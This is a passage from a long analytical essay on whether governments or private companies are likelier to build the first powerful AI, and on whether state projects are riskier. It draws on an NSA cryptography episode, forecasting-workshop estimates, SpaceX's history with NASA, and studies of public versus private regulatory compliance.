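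The NSA may already have known about the attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and messaging. In 2015 the agency dropped the common 256-bit curve from its list of methods for top-secret information and required a 384-bit one. It also put RSA, an older method, back on the list at the lower level of strength it no longer accepted for curves, and advised suppliers who still used RSA not to spend much on switching to curves. The NSA cited progress in quantum computing, but quantum computers would threaten RSA too, so Wang thinks the agency was quietly steering people away from a weakness in the curves.

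The new guidance fits the theory that the NSA already knew about the attack. Organizations that can't yet adopt the new standards may fall back on methods from the 2015 list, which still includes the larger curves. Wang asks how the NSA could be so sure that the attack wouldn't soon extend to those curves if it had only just heard of it. On this theory, the agency was alarmed because other people were about to learn its secret. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is circumstantial. The two companies have not named the affected algorithms, and an agency may prefer longer keys simply because it is cautious.

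If Wang is right, the NSA was at least eleven years ahead and two companies caught up within months. If not, the companies found something the NSA had missed. Either way, the companies used AI models that they had built and the government had not. The NSA may well know other things about codes that nobody else does. But its old lead came from employing many of the best mathematicians when few others in the field were hiring, and AI companies now have much bigger budgets and automated mathematicians. An NSA essay quoted in *NSA on the Future of National Cybersecurity* had already suggested that, as private companies became more capable, the security agencies should keep only the work that government does better or must do alone.

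The state gained a different advantage from the episode. The companies reported the discovery, so the state didn't need to make it itself, and it then helped decide what the public would hear and when. A government in that position can be well informed about the most advanced AI without building any.

### What could be hidden

All the spending figures come from public information, so they could miss a secret government project. Outsiders have already underestimated how much the US government does with AI. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Some of the NSA's best tools have long been highly classified.

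Estimates of worldwide AI compute are too imprecise to rule out a large hidden project. An error of 5% would be unsurprising, and 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is a million, about the minimum that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the time. Epoch AI also tracks individual data centers with satellite images and permits, but its database covers only an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Most of the rest is presumably ordinary commercial computing, though outsiders can't check every building.

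Other signs would be harder to hide. Anthropic's data centers drew up to about 1,400 megawatts at the end of 2025, and a secret project of the same size would need as much power, even if it used many sites. It would also need some of the few people who know how to train a leading model. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. AI companies publish less than physicists did, but competitors and journalists would notice if a few hundred of the companies' best researchers disappeared. A secret project that is level with the leading companies therefore seems unlikely. A smaller one that adapts their models for spying or war seems almost certain, but it would not mean that a state had built powerful AI first.

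### The 2025 workshop

The most careful forecast, from the 2025 workshop, is a 34% chance that a US-led project will build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. In principle, one could test for such a speedup by giving some research teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the new system, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used it.

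The participants divided the 34% among five forms of project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also lists their reasons, and the table includes one reason on each side.

| Form | Chance | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% | The government wouldn't have to pick a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
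| One private contractor | 9% | Companies already want to build such a system and would welcome the money | The government would have to pick a winner |
| Government laboratory | 4% | A ban on private work could free researchers for hire | Government laboratories are far behind |
| Nationalization during the project | 4% | A sudden disaster might demand quick action | The public and lobbyists would probably object |
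| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% | An adversary's military breakthrough might demand it | Companies are already trying to build the system |

Consortia and contractors account for 23 of the 34 percentage points. So even if the state leads the project, companies' employees will probably do much of the work. The scenario in which a government laboratory beats the industry with its own staff accounts for only 4%.

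The forecast is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 11% to 61%, and the professional forecasters averaged 28% while the policy experts averaged 40%. The experts may know more about Washington, or people who have worked in government may overestimate its importance. Three hours of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Two studies are the only evidence that this kind of exercise can predict events decades ahead. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a government project only a 13% chance at about the same time as this forecast, although their question was slightly different because it was about "transformative AI".

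The workshop also asked only about the United States. A figure for all states must include the chance that a foreign government comes first. Suppose an American project has an 85% chance of winning, and a foreign winner would be state-led 60% of the time. The chance that some state wins is then 0.85 × 0.34 + 0.15 × 0.60, or about 38%. Both assumptions are only illustrative, but the total stays below half unless foreign projects have a much better chance than their share of the world's compute suggests.

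### Which past inventions AI resembles

Before their final forecasts, the participants saw data on 35 American innovations in five reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to AI to give a starting estimate. The organizers calculated what fraction of each class the government had led. The last column of the table uses the formula for dividing risk between the two sectors to show how dangerous a state-led project would have to be, compared with a private one, for states to account for more of the total risk.

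| Reference class | Led by the US government | Danger ratio at which the risks are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% | 3.3 |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | 1.5 |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% | 0.75 |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering projects | 63% | 0.59 |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% | 0.28 |

Two people could use the same formula and agree on every fact about how governments and companies behave, yet reach opposite conclusions about which to worry about more. Someone who thinks of AI as the next step in a series of AI models should worry more about companies, unless state projects are over three times as dangerous. Someone who thinks of it as a megaproject should worry more about states, even if state projects are three times as safe as company ones.

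AI belongs to all five classes, so the organizers also provided a tool that estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the government's share. With equal weight on each class, it put that share at 59%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but their final forecasts still averaged 34%. They evidently thought present conditions, such as the companies' head start, mattered more than history.

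They were probably right, at least about the megaprojects. The reason to expect governments to lead very expensive projects is that nobody else can afford them, but companies can afford AI. They are now spending about 0.8% of US GDP on AI infrastructure, eight times the threshold for the megaproject class. The class of past AI developments has the opposite bias, because it includes only models with more than 1,000 citations, and a secret government model would never get any. But it has the advantage of covering the same technology and many of the same organizations.

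A base-rate study from 2024 looked at 27.5 important innovations between 1886 and 2023. Its author counted an innovation as government-controlled if the US government could make at least half the important decisions about developing and using it. By that standard the government had controlled the equivalent of 7.7 of them, or 28%. The share was higher in some conditions:

- During the world wars and the Cold War it was 35%, compared with 19% in peacetime.
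- For projects that would cost over a billion dollars in today's economy it was 38%, compared with 24% for cheaper ones.

Allowing for a new cold war with China gave an estimate of 30% for AGI. Counting each expensive project three times, because AI is also expensive, gave 31%.

The study and the workshop drew on the same three kinds of technology (general-purpose, ambitious, and both civilian and military), so these results aren't independent support for the workshop's 34%. The study's percentage is lower than the workshop's figures for those kinds partly because the study included inventions from other countries, which the US government could hardly have led, while the workshop left them out. The study's result is therefore closer to an estimate of the chance that the US government controls the first AGI built anywhere in the world.

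The labels are also open to dispute. One critic objected that the study listed the US government as having no control over the airplane, even though aircraft companies were all working for the government during the Second World War. The study also listed it as having no control over the decoding of the human genome, which the critic said the government had largely started, funded and directed. The critic also found the list arbitrary, since it had one entry for all of nanotechnology and another for a single kind of virus experiment. The author replied that the label for the airplane referred to the Wright brothers, who had no connection with the government at the time. The critic answered that, by that logic, AI can never be government-controlled, because a few academics invented neural networks decades ago with minimal government involvement. That example is itself debatable, since the US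 Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network.

The author conceded that the labels were approximate but pointed out that nobody knows which stage of AI development will be crucial. That uncertainty also makes the result fragile. Counting the airplane and the genome as government-controlled would raise the total from 7.7 to 9.7 out of 27.5, or from 28% to 35%. Those two changes affect the result more than the adjustments for war and cost that the study was designed to explore.

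### Electricity, computers and bombs

Aschenbrenner expects the state to take charge of AI because it will be enormously powerful and essential to armies. A critic replies that electricity is also both of these things. No tank or missile factory can run without it, but the United States never had a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private companies developed it, and the government became a customer. The critic says much the same of steel, explosives, computing and the internet.

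In the critic's view, nuclear weapons are the exception because the government oversees almost their whole supply chain. For most weapons, it can leave the early stages of production open and protect only the last few steps. A foreign power with electricity and jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and engineers. AI may be like most weapons in this respect. A general model could be a raw material that many customers combine with their own data and tools, and an army would then need to keep only its own additions secret.

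The examples are less helpful than they seem. Britain and France nationalized their electricity industries in the 1940s, but that was long after electric power was invented, and they didn't do it to keep a military secret. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, under a contract with the University of Pennsylvania, and the military also funded the precursor to the internet. Companies took over both technologies after the state had paid for the early work. So computing is evidence that an industry can remain private, but it is poor evidence that a private project will come first. In AI, the order has been reversed, with companies leading and the state getting involved late.

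A more direct reply is that AI, unlike electricity, has a bottleneck. A rival that wants an equally good model needs a huge number of advanced chips, unless it can steal the finished model. Governments can restrict access to chips, as the United States already has, and guard model weights. This gives the US government a strong reason to get involved, as it did with uranium enrichment. But it could protect chips and weights through export controls and security rules, without deciding when training starts and stops. The comparison with uranium therefore supports close supervision more than a state-led project.

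The more a model can do without much adaptation, the weaker the comparison between AI and a raw material becomes. When the critic wrote in 2024, models needed a lot of extra software to complete even modest programming tasks. But a model that finds weaknesses in the internet's cryptography during routine testing is useful to a spy agency without adaptation. If more abilities emerge this way, AI will look less like electricity, and officials will find it harder to remain ordinary customers.

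### Faster progress inside the companies

Governments are slow to start large projects. Three years passed between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the start of the Manhattan Project. Four of the workshop's participants thought the crucial AI system might arrive within several years, before the government had a plan to build one.

That worry has become more serious since the workshop. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published an estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. At the doubled rate, a three-year delay like the one before the Manhattan Project would put a government as far behind as a six-year delay would have at the earlier rate.

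The finding is more informative than what Anthropic published earlier in the year. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its case about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used its models, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The November assessment had better data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A doubling in the pace of improvement also differs from the workshop's threshold, which is a tenfold increase in the speed of research.

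Faster progress helps companies because it leaves the state less time to start and gives the leading developers better tools for building the next model. A new government laboratory would not have those tools unless it bought or took them. Faster progress could also frighten officials into acting sooner. But when the work on cryptography alarmed the NSA, the administration asked the companies to pause, and it has not so far announced a project of its own. A pause would slow the leading companies without putting the state ahead of them.

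Three workshop participants thought that the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had finished it and officials had seen what it could do. By the two-part test, the company would then have built powerful AI first, and it would already have made any mistakes that cause misalignment. But the government might have its own copy within weeks, and the danger of misuse would then depend on both the company and the government.

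## What the comparison with private spaceflight shows

A company that builds powerful AI first will owe much to government-funded research. SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk founded in 2002, owes a similar debt to NASA, the US space agency, and people draw opposite lessons from it. Some argue that private rockets succeeded only after governments had spent half a century learning how to reach orbit, so states are needed to develop such technology first. Others answer that SpaceX then reached orbit for a fraction of the price, so states are poor builders.

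Both arguments appeared in a debate in June 2010, weeks after SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket first flew. Sam Dinkin, a writer for the online magazine The Space Review, compared the Army's Redstone missile, which he said had cost $700 million in inflation-adjusted dollars, with SpaceX's rockets, which he thought had cost $130 million. He also compared the Army's ENIAC computer with the far cheaper Apple I. The magazine then ran a rebuttal. *Picking up the torch vs. dropping the ball* (2010) pointed out that ENIAC and the Redstone were early attempts at new technologies, whereas Apple and SpaceX inherited decades of public research. The $130 million was also only one investor's stake. Musk put the cost of developing the rockets at $350–400 million, and much of that came from NASA.

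### The 2013 exchange

A skeptic brought spaceflight into the argument about AI in the 2013 LessWrong thread on Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk. The skeptic thought that a market might have built nuclear arsenals more efficiently than the state did, but saw no good way to check this with weapons.

In reply, a commenter agreed that companies can sometimes produce a technology more cheaply, but argued that AGI would be such a threat to security that governments would forbid private work on it, just as they stop companies from selling advanced weapons privately. The commenter thought a government with no competitors would only have to be "not totally ineffective" rather than efficient, but conceded that companies might move too quickly for a ban to stop them.

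If that is right, the relative skill of governments and companies matters much less than whether governments ban private work. Spaceflight is a fair test, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. The US government still allowed private rockets, and in 1984 Congress passed a law to encourage them. The Department of Transportation set up an office to regulate and promote them.

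The state hindered private spaceflight mostly by competing with it. NASA carried commercial satellites on the Space Shuttle at subsidized prices until 1986, when President Reagan stopped the practice after the loss of the Challenger. According to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of its cargo program, the agency also saw a proposed private orbital laboratory as a threat to its own space station. The proposal failed after congressional hearings in 1988.

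So governments don't always ban a private technology that has obvious military uses. But the US government could risk licensing private rockets because it kept control of the warheads. Civilian and military AI are hard to separate, so there may be no comparable part of AI that the government could keep to itself, and the 2013 prediction could still come true. The export-control directive of June 2026 is the closest the United States has come to a ban so far.

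Another comment in the thread makes a better case for the state. The commenter wrote that most fundamental research happens in public institutions or on public grants, and that economists expect companies to spend too little on it. The usual explanation is that competitors can also use a basic discovery, so the company that made it can't keep all the benefits. This is a reason to expect public research to come before private products, but it doesn't help predict who will build the most advanced products later.

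### What SpaceX took from NASA

The clearest example of SpaceX using NASA's work is the heat shield of Dragon, the capsule SpaceX built to carry cargo to the International Space Station. In the 1990s, NASA's Ames Research Center developed and patented PICA, a light material that protects a spacecraft by slowly burning away. PICA protected the Stardust probe as it returned through the atmosphere in 2006 with samples from a comet. SpaceX then made its own variant, PICA-X. *Post-Flight Evaluation of PICA and PICA-X* compares the two materials after both had flown.

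NASA supplied people and test facilities as well as the recipe. Dan Rasky, one of PICA's original developers, spent most of 2008 working half time at SpaceX, where he had his own desk and badge. SpaceX also used NASA's arc jets, machines that blast samples with extremely hot gas, because nowhere else could test the shield at the temperatures it would meet. Rasky described the collaboration in *NASA + SpaceX Work Together* (Chambers and Rasky, 2013), written with Chambers, who led the heat shield project at SpaceX. Both men had reasons to make the partnership look good, but they are specific about who contributed what.

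SpaceX's own contribution was speed. Five engineers and six or seven technicians designed, built and qualified the shield in under four years. At one meeting Musk asked Rasky which method of making PICA he preferred, heard his reasons, and adopted it on the spot. At NASA the same suggestion would have led to studies and more meetings. Rasky found Musk's quick decision "exhilarating and a little alarming", because he might have been wrong.

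SpaceX's Merlin engine drew on NASA work less directly. It mixes its propellants with a pintle injector, a central post that sprays one liquid into the other. TRW, a NASA contractor, used the same kind of injector in the engine that lowered Apollo astronauts to the Moon in 1969. Tom Mueller, who led the Merlin's design, had worked on such engines at TRW. Barber-Nichols, the firm that supplied the pump for the early Merlins, had also worked on the pump for Fastrac, a low-cost NASA engine of the 1990s. But the Merlin was a new engine, and NASA had canceled Fastrac before it flew.

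TRW was a private company too, and so was Chrysler, which produced the Redstone missile. Much of the rocket knowledge credited to the government was held by contractors' employees. Apollo was still state-led by the two-part test for AI projects, because NASA decided what to build and took delivery of it. SpaceX differed from TRW mainly in that it decided for itself what to build and kept its rockets.

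NASA also affected the design of Falcon 9. SpaceX had planned a rocket with five engines, but chose nine because of the space station's cargo needs. Two Shuttle flights tested the laser sensor that Dragon would use to approach the station. Mike Horkachuck, NASA's project executive for SpaceX, recalled that the company's staff arrived with an "I know it all" attitude and took a while to accept help.

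### Fifty years behind

Companies usually reached each milestone decades after a state had.

| Achievement | First state success | First success by a company's own vehicle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | Orbital Sciences' Pegasus, April 1990 | 32 years |
| Orbit with a liquid-fuel rocket | Soviet Union, October 1957 | SpaceX's Falcon 1, September 2008 | 51 years |
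| Capsule recovered from orbit | United States, August 1960 | SpaceX's Dragon, December 2010 | 50 years |
| People in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | SpaceX's Dragon, May 2020 | 59 years |
| Cargo to a space station | Soviet Union, January 1978 | SpaceX's Dragon, May 2012 | 34 years |
| Orbital rocket's booster landed on its engines | None before SpaceX | SpaceX's Falcon 9, December 2015 | Company first |

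In the first five rows, the company already knew that the thing could be done and roughly how, so it didn't have to spend money finding out which approaches were hopeless. The last row shows that after catching up with governments, SpaceX went further. The US Defense Department had flown a small test rocket in 1993 that could land upright, but no state had brought back the booster of an orbital rocket this way before SpaceX did.

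Governments were not quite the first to fund rocketry, either. Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926 with a grant from the Smithsonian Institution, and it rose 41 feet. The Guggenheim family paid for most of his work in the 1930s. Germany's army paid for the much larger step to the V-2, the first missile to reach space. So private money can start a field, but rocketry depended on governments during its expensive middle stage, when rockets were too large for a private patron to fund and of no use to customers.

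### What NASA paid, and what it bought

In 2005 NASA set aside $500 million to help companies develop ways of carrying cargo to the space station. In August 2006 SpaceX signed an agreement worth $278 million, which NASA paid in installments as the company met milestones. NASA later added $118 million, partly because the work was running late. The final demonstration flight, planned for September 2009, took place in May 2012. By Hackler's account, NASA paid a total of $396 million and SpaceX put in about $454 million, so the public share was about 47%.

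That share leaves out NASA's promise of future business. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights. In a 2011 market assessment, NASA called its own needs the "foundational market" for such services and compared them to the airmail contracts that supported America's first airlines from 1925. Boeing told NASA that the agency's business alone could justify building a crew capsule.

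After the 2012 flight Musk said, "We could not have started SpaceX" without NASA's help. This can't be literally true, because he started it four years before the cargo agreement. He was also thanking his most important customer. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, was more believable when she said that without NASA, SpaceX would probably be "limping along".

Rocketplane Kistler, the other company NASA chose in 2006, struggled to raise money without a guaranteed customer. It inherited a rocket whose hardware was 75% complete in 2004, and it met its early technical milestones on time. But it raised only $300 million of the $500 million it needed, and NASA ended the agreement in October 2007. The company's president blamed NASA for not promising to buy flights. SpaceX had no such promise in 2007 either, but Musk could put in his own fortune and find other investors in Silicon Valley.

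This failure also matters for the argument about cost. The Space Review's *Can the private sector make a breakthrough in space access?* lists Kistler and Rotary Rocket among many private failures. Comparing SpaceX with NASA means comparing the most successful of many companies with a single agency. NASA had expensive failures of its own, such as the X-33 spaceplane, canceled in 2001, but a fair estimate of private development costs should include the money investors lost on the other companies.

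Small samples can also mislead in favor of government programs. By mid-2010 SpaceX had launched six rockets and lost three. India's state space agency, which Dinkin had cited as an expensive government failure, had launched its main rocket 16 times with 14 complete successes.

### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

The best-known evidence that companies build more cheaply comes from NASA. In late 2010, its analysts estimated the cost of developing Falcon 9 using a computer model based on more than 130 past space projects, then revised the estimate after visiting SpaceX. The figures below are from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), except for SpaceX's actual spending, which comes from the market assessment.

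| | NASA's higher estimate | NASA's lower estimate | What SpaceX spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | $3,977 million | $1,695 million | |
| After the visit | $1,383 million | $443 million | |
| Actual | | | About $390 million |

The higher estimate was at first based on NASA's traditional methods, and the lower one on a more commercial approach. After the visit, the higher estimate was based on a cost-plus contract, in which the government repays the contractor's costs, adds a fee and supervises the work closely. The lower one was based on a fixed-price contract, in which the contractor pays for any overrun. NASA verified SpaceX's figure of $390 million, which includes $90 million for the smaller Falcon 1.

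The famous factor of ten comes from dividing NASA's higher estimate, $3,977 million, by $390 million. NASA cut that estimate by almost two-thirds in 2011 after finding mistakes in the inputs. For example, the analysts had counted the weight of some structures as electronics, and hadn't known how much SpaceX was reusing from Falcon 1 or buying off the shelf. *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, by the NASA analyst Zapata, still used the factor of ten in 2017.

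Even the revised estimates exaggerate the difference. The cost-plus figure includes about $483 million for the contractor's fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected costs, which the fixed-price figure omits. Without these items, the cost-plus estimate is $900 million, about twice the fixed-price one. The analysts also assumed in their model that a fixed-price team would be "efficient" and its management "lean", so some of the remaining gap reflects their assumptions about companies rather than evidence.

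SpaceX's actual spending is better evidence. It was 28% of NASA's revised cost-plus estimate, or 43% if the estimate leaves out the fee, support and reserve. A saving of 57% to 72% is still very large, but the spending figure doesn't cover the full cost of setting up a rocket company. *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk* puts total spending at $800 million, including Dragon, launch sites and a factory.

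NASA did not work out exactly why its predictions were so far off. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its modest buildings, and making parts itself, because it estimated that every dollar it paid a subcontractor really cost three to five dollars. A government laboratory could in principle do all of this, but a public agency has to keep the support of legislators who want contracts for their own districts. *Picking up the torch vs. dropping the ball* mentions this need for broad support as one explanation for lower efficiency.

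Running costs fell as well. Zapata estimated that each kilogram of cargo delivered to the station cost NASA about $89,000 with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, the second company in the program, compared with $272,000 with the Shuttle. He counted failed deliveries as zero kilograms, which makes the companies' figures more credible. However, the money spent on the Shuttle also paid for carrying astronauts and large pieces of the station.

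But a company's low costs don't necessarily mean low prices for the government. Harvard Business School credits SpaceX with cutting the cost of reaching orbit by a factor of 18. Yet *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (Space Insider, 2025) reports that the amount NASA pays launch companies for its missions has been rising by about 4% a year. One possible explanation it gives is that government customers need extra safety checks and custom work, which the advertised price doesn't include. A government that relies on companies to build its AI may therefore save a lot at first and less later, especially if few suppliers remain.

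### Public money in early AI

AI followed a similar path at first. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private patron, paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. The larger sums came from governments, mostly from the American military.

The Navy funded the perceptron, which Rosenblatt presented in 1958. Like all neural networks, it learned by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. In 1963 ARPA (now DARPA) gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for Project MAC, which supported the university's AI researchers. Most of them worked on programs that followed explicit rules, and neural networks went out of fashion at the end of the 1960s.

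The Navy's research office was still funding neural network research in 1986, when it and a private foundation supported the work behind an influential paper on backpropagation by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Backpropagation works backward from a network's mistakes to calculate how to adjust each connection, and developers still use it to train models.

DARPA also tried to build complete AI systems. In 1983 it started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade on projects such as a driverless military vehicle and an electronic copilot. The program missed most of its targets, but it helped pay for the van in which Carnegie Mellon researchers tested ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer by watching a human driver.

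Companies took part in AI much earlier than they did in spaceflight. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, trained a neural network to read handwritten zip codes, and within about ten years banks were using its descendants to read checks. The training examples came from the US Postal Service. Another public body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, collected the handwriting that LeCun and others used to make MNIST, which was for years the standard test for such programs.

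ImageNet, the collection of millions of labeled pictures that Fei-Fei Li's team released in 2009, also relied on a mix of public and private money. The team sorted the pictures using WordNet, a database of English words that the National Science Foundation had supported. Li had trouble winning federal grants for ImageNet itself, and companies including Google and Microsoft supported her research.

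Canada kept neural network research going when few others were interested. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets much of its money from the government, funded a small program under Hinton at the University of Toronto. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used ImageNet to train AlexNet, a network that recognized objects in pictures far better than its competitors. They trained it on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games.

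Gamers had paid for most of the development of those cards, but the government had helped turn them into scientific instruments. DARPA supported Brook, a Stanford University project that made graphics chips easier to program for purposes other than graphics. Its leader, Ian Buck, joined Nvidia, which released a successor called CUDA in 2007. Ten years later the Energy Department gave six companies, including Nvidia, $258 million to develop technology for its next supercomputers.

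Companies took the lead within a few years of AlexNet. Google bought the three researchers' start-up in 2013, and Sutskever left in 2015 to help found OpenAI. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. The AI companies hired people who had learned their trade on public grants, much as SpaceX had hired Mueller from a company that built its expertise working on Apollo.

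### Where the two histories differ

| | Spaceflight | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who went first? | States flew complete systems decades before companies did | Governments funded much of the early research, but companies built the leading general models |
| Who was the companies' main early customer? | NASA | Businesses and the public |
| Was there a civilian market? | Yes, for satellites, but it supported few new rocket companies | Yes, a large one soon after the first useful products |
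| Did people publish their results? | NASA shared much of its civilian work, while missile research was secret | Almost everyone published until about 2020, but the leading companies now withhold a lot |

NASA had been sending people into orbit for almost half a century when it hired SpaceX to carry its cargo. No government has had a similar lead in general-purpose AI models. The US government paid for professors, data and parts, but a company was the first to build something like GPT-3. AI companies therefore had to spend a great deal of money before anyone knew whether the approach would work, a risk SpaceX mostly avoided.

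The argument about cost is hard to apply to AI. SpaceX was cheap partly because it was efficient and partly because it came second, and nobody has separated the two effects. In AI, a new state project would come second. It could skip the approaches that companies found useless, and might build a comparable model for less than they spent. Spaceflight could then be a reason to expect a government to catch up rather than to fail.

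One modest example is Falcon, a language model released in 2023 by the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. The institute relied largely on published methods and rented its computing power from Amazon. Falcon's largest version was briefly among the best models that anyone could download, but it was behind OpenAI's GPT-4.

Catching up has probably become harder since then, because companies are more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training compute. NASA gave SpaceX access to its research, its test equipment and one of the inventors of its heat shield, because it wanted SpaceX to succeed. A government could get the same help from an AI company only by paying for it, hiring the staff or using legal force.

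The difference in customers also changes how much influence a government has. In 2008 NASA could have ruined SpaceX by giving its contract to another company. The leading AI companies sell mostly to businesses and the public, so losing a government contract would hurt them but probably not put them out of business. A government that wants to control them has to rely more on its laws, as the US government did in June 2026.

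A civilian market also helps to explain why companies lead in some parts of spaceflight and not in others. Companies now launch most American satellites because customers pay for those launches, while governments still fund telescopes and probes to Saturn because hardly anyone else would. CNAS (2017), a Washington policy institute, describes how NASA was developing its own giant rocket, the Space Launch System, while also buying flights from companies. By this reasoning, companies should keep their lead over states in AI for as long as customers want more capable models and can pay for them.

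Both histories support the claim about origins. Governments paid for important research in each field long before it could earn a profit, although private patrons helped at the very start of spaceflight and companies contributed early to AI. Someone who wants public control of AI could argue from this that the public deserves a share of the proceeds, much as Bernie Sanders does. But early government funding doesn't mean that a government will build powerful AI first. NASA had helped SpaceX a great deal by 2012, yet by 2015 SpaceX was landing boosters that NASA had no equivalent for.

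A low price also doesn't make a developer safe. SpaceX saved time and money partly by letting Musk settle technical questions in a meeting. As The Planetary Society (2020) puts it, the company answers only to him, while NASA can't change course without political support. A quick decision about a heat shield on an unmanned capsule was a reasonable gamble, because a failure would have destroyed one capsule and the engineers would have learned something from it. A company that trained a dangerously misaligned model might not get a second try, so the studies and extra meetings that Rasky was glad to escape could be worth the time and money.

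## Whether state projects have more accidents than private ones

An accident here means unintended harm, whether from a leaking pipe or a misaligned AI system. If slow procedures make people careful, a public agency should have fewer accidents than a company, and NASA's extra meetings may be worth the time they take. But a public agency may also be harder to inspect, fine or shut down.

No state laboratory competes with the leading AI companies, so nobody can yet compare public and private accident rates in AI. Researchers have compared them in older industries, where public and private organizations do the same hazardous work under the same rules.

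### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) counted how often public and private facilities broke two US environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

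They chose these industries because a public hospital does much the same job as a private one and must meet the same standards. They also controlled for other differences, such as the size of a polluter, a utility's water source, earlier violations, and the surrounding county's income and unemployment rate.

| Violation | How common it was overall | At public facilities, compared with similar private ones |
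|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 11% of plants and hospitals in a given year | About 9% more likely |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act | 5% of plants and hospitals in a given year | About 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 0.15 per utility per year | 14% more |
| Failure to test water or report the results | 0.69 per utility per year | 29% more |

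Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the Clean Air Act than a private one. For other kinds of punishment, the differences were only 1% to 3%, small enough to be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both results to politics. A company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the head of a public agency has to persuade politicians to pay for it. A fine on a public agency takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close the US Navy. Agencies also have allies in the legislature. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, Congress gave it an exemption.

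Only some of this would apply to a state AI laboratory. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. A town that can't afford to repair its waterworks has little in common with a national project that spends 1% of GDP. But penalties would probably be even weaker in AI, because an inspector who wanted to stop a training run at a defense laboratory would have to overrule people with much better access to the president.

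The violations in the table are also not accidents. A utility that sends in a water sample late has broken the law without hurting anyone. Konisky and Teodoro still consider testing and reporting failures a better sign of how ownership affects management than water quality, which depends partly on the river or well the water comes from. The gap between public and private utilities is largest for those failures. This is a bad sign for state AI projects, because much AI safety work consists of testing systems and reporting the results honestly.

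The evidence is weaker outside these industries. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the Clean Air Act sample to every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance. They found only one earlier large comparison of public and private compliance. In that 2008 study, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that public and private water systems differed little, other things being equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the 2008 results do contain several differences and broadly agree with their own.

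The two pairs of researchers may disagree mostly about what counts as a small difference. A 14% increase can seem large, but it amounts to 0.02 extra violations per utility a year, or one every 50 years.

In China in the early 2000s, by contrast, large state coal mines were far safer per ton than small township and village mines, many of which were privately run. The small mines produced about a third of the country's coal but had most of its coal-mining deaths. The state mines also had modern machinery, so the difference may be due more to size and equipment than to ownership. A state AI laboratory and its private rivals would probably be closer in size, which makes the American studies more relevant.

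The American differences alone are too small to make states the larger source of risk. With a 34% chance that a state builds powerful AI first, a state project would have to be about 1.9 times as dangerous as a private one for states to account for most of the risk. The largest ratio in the table is 1.29. If that applied to AI catastrophes, state projects would account for 0.34 × 1.29 ÷ (0.34 × 1.29 + 0.66), or about 40% of the risk. The view that state projects are several times as dangerous would need other support.

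According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said privatization "could be a solution" but not the only one. He said stronger incentives and practical help might also make public agencies comply.

### Nuclear reactors and the profit motive

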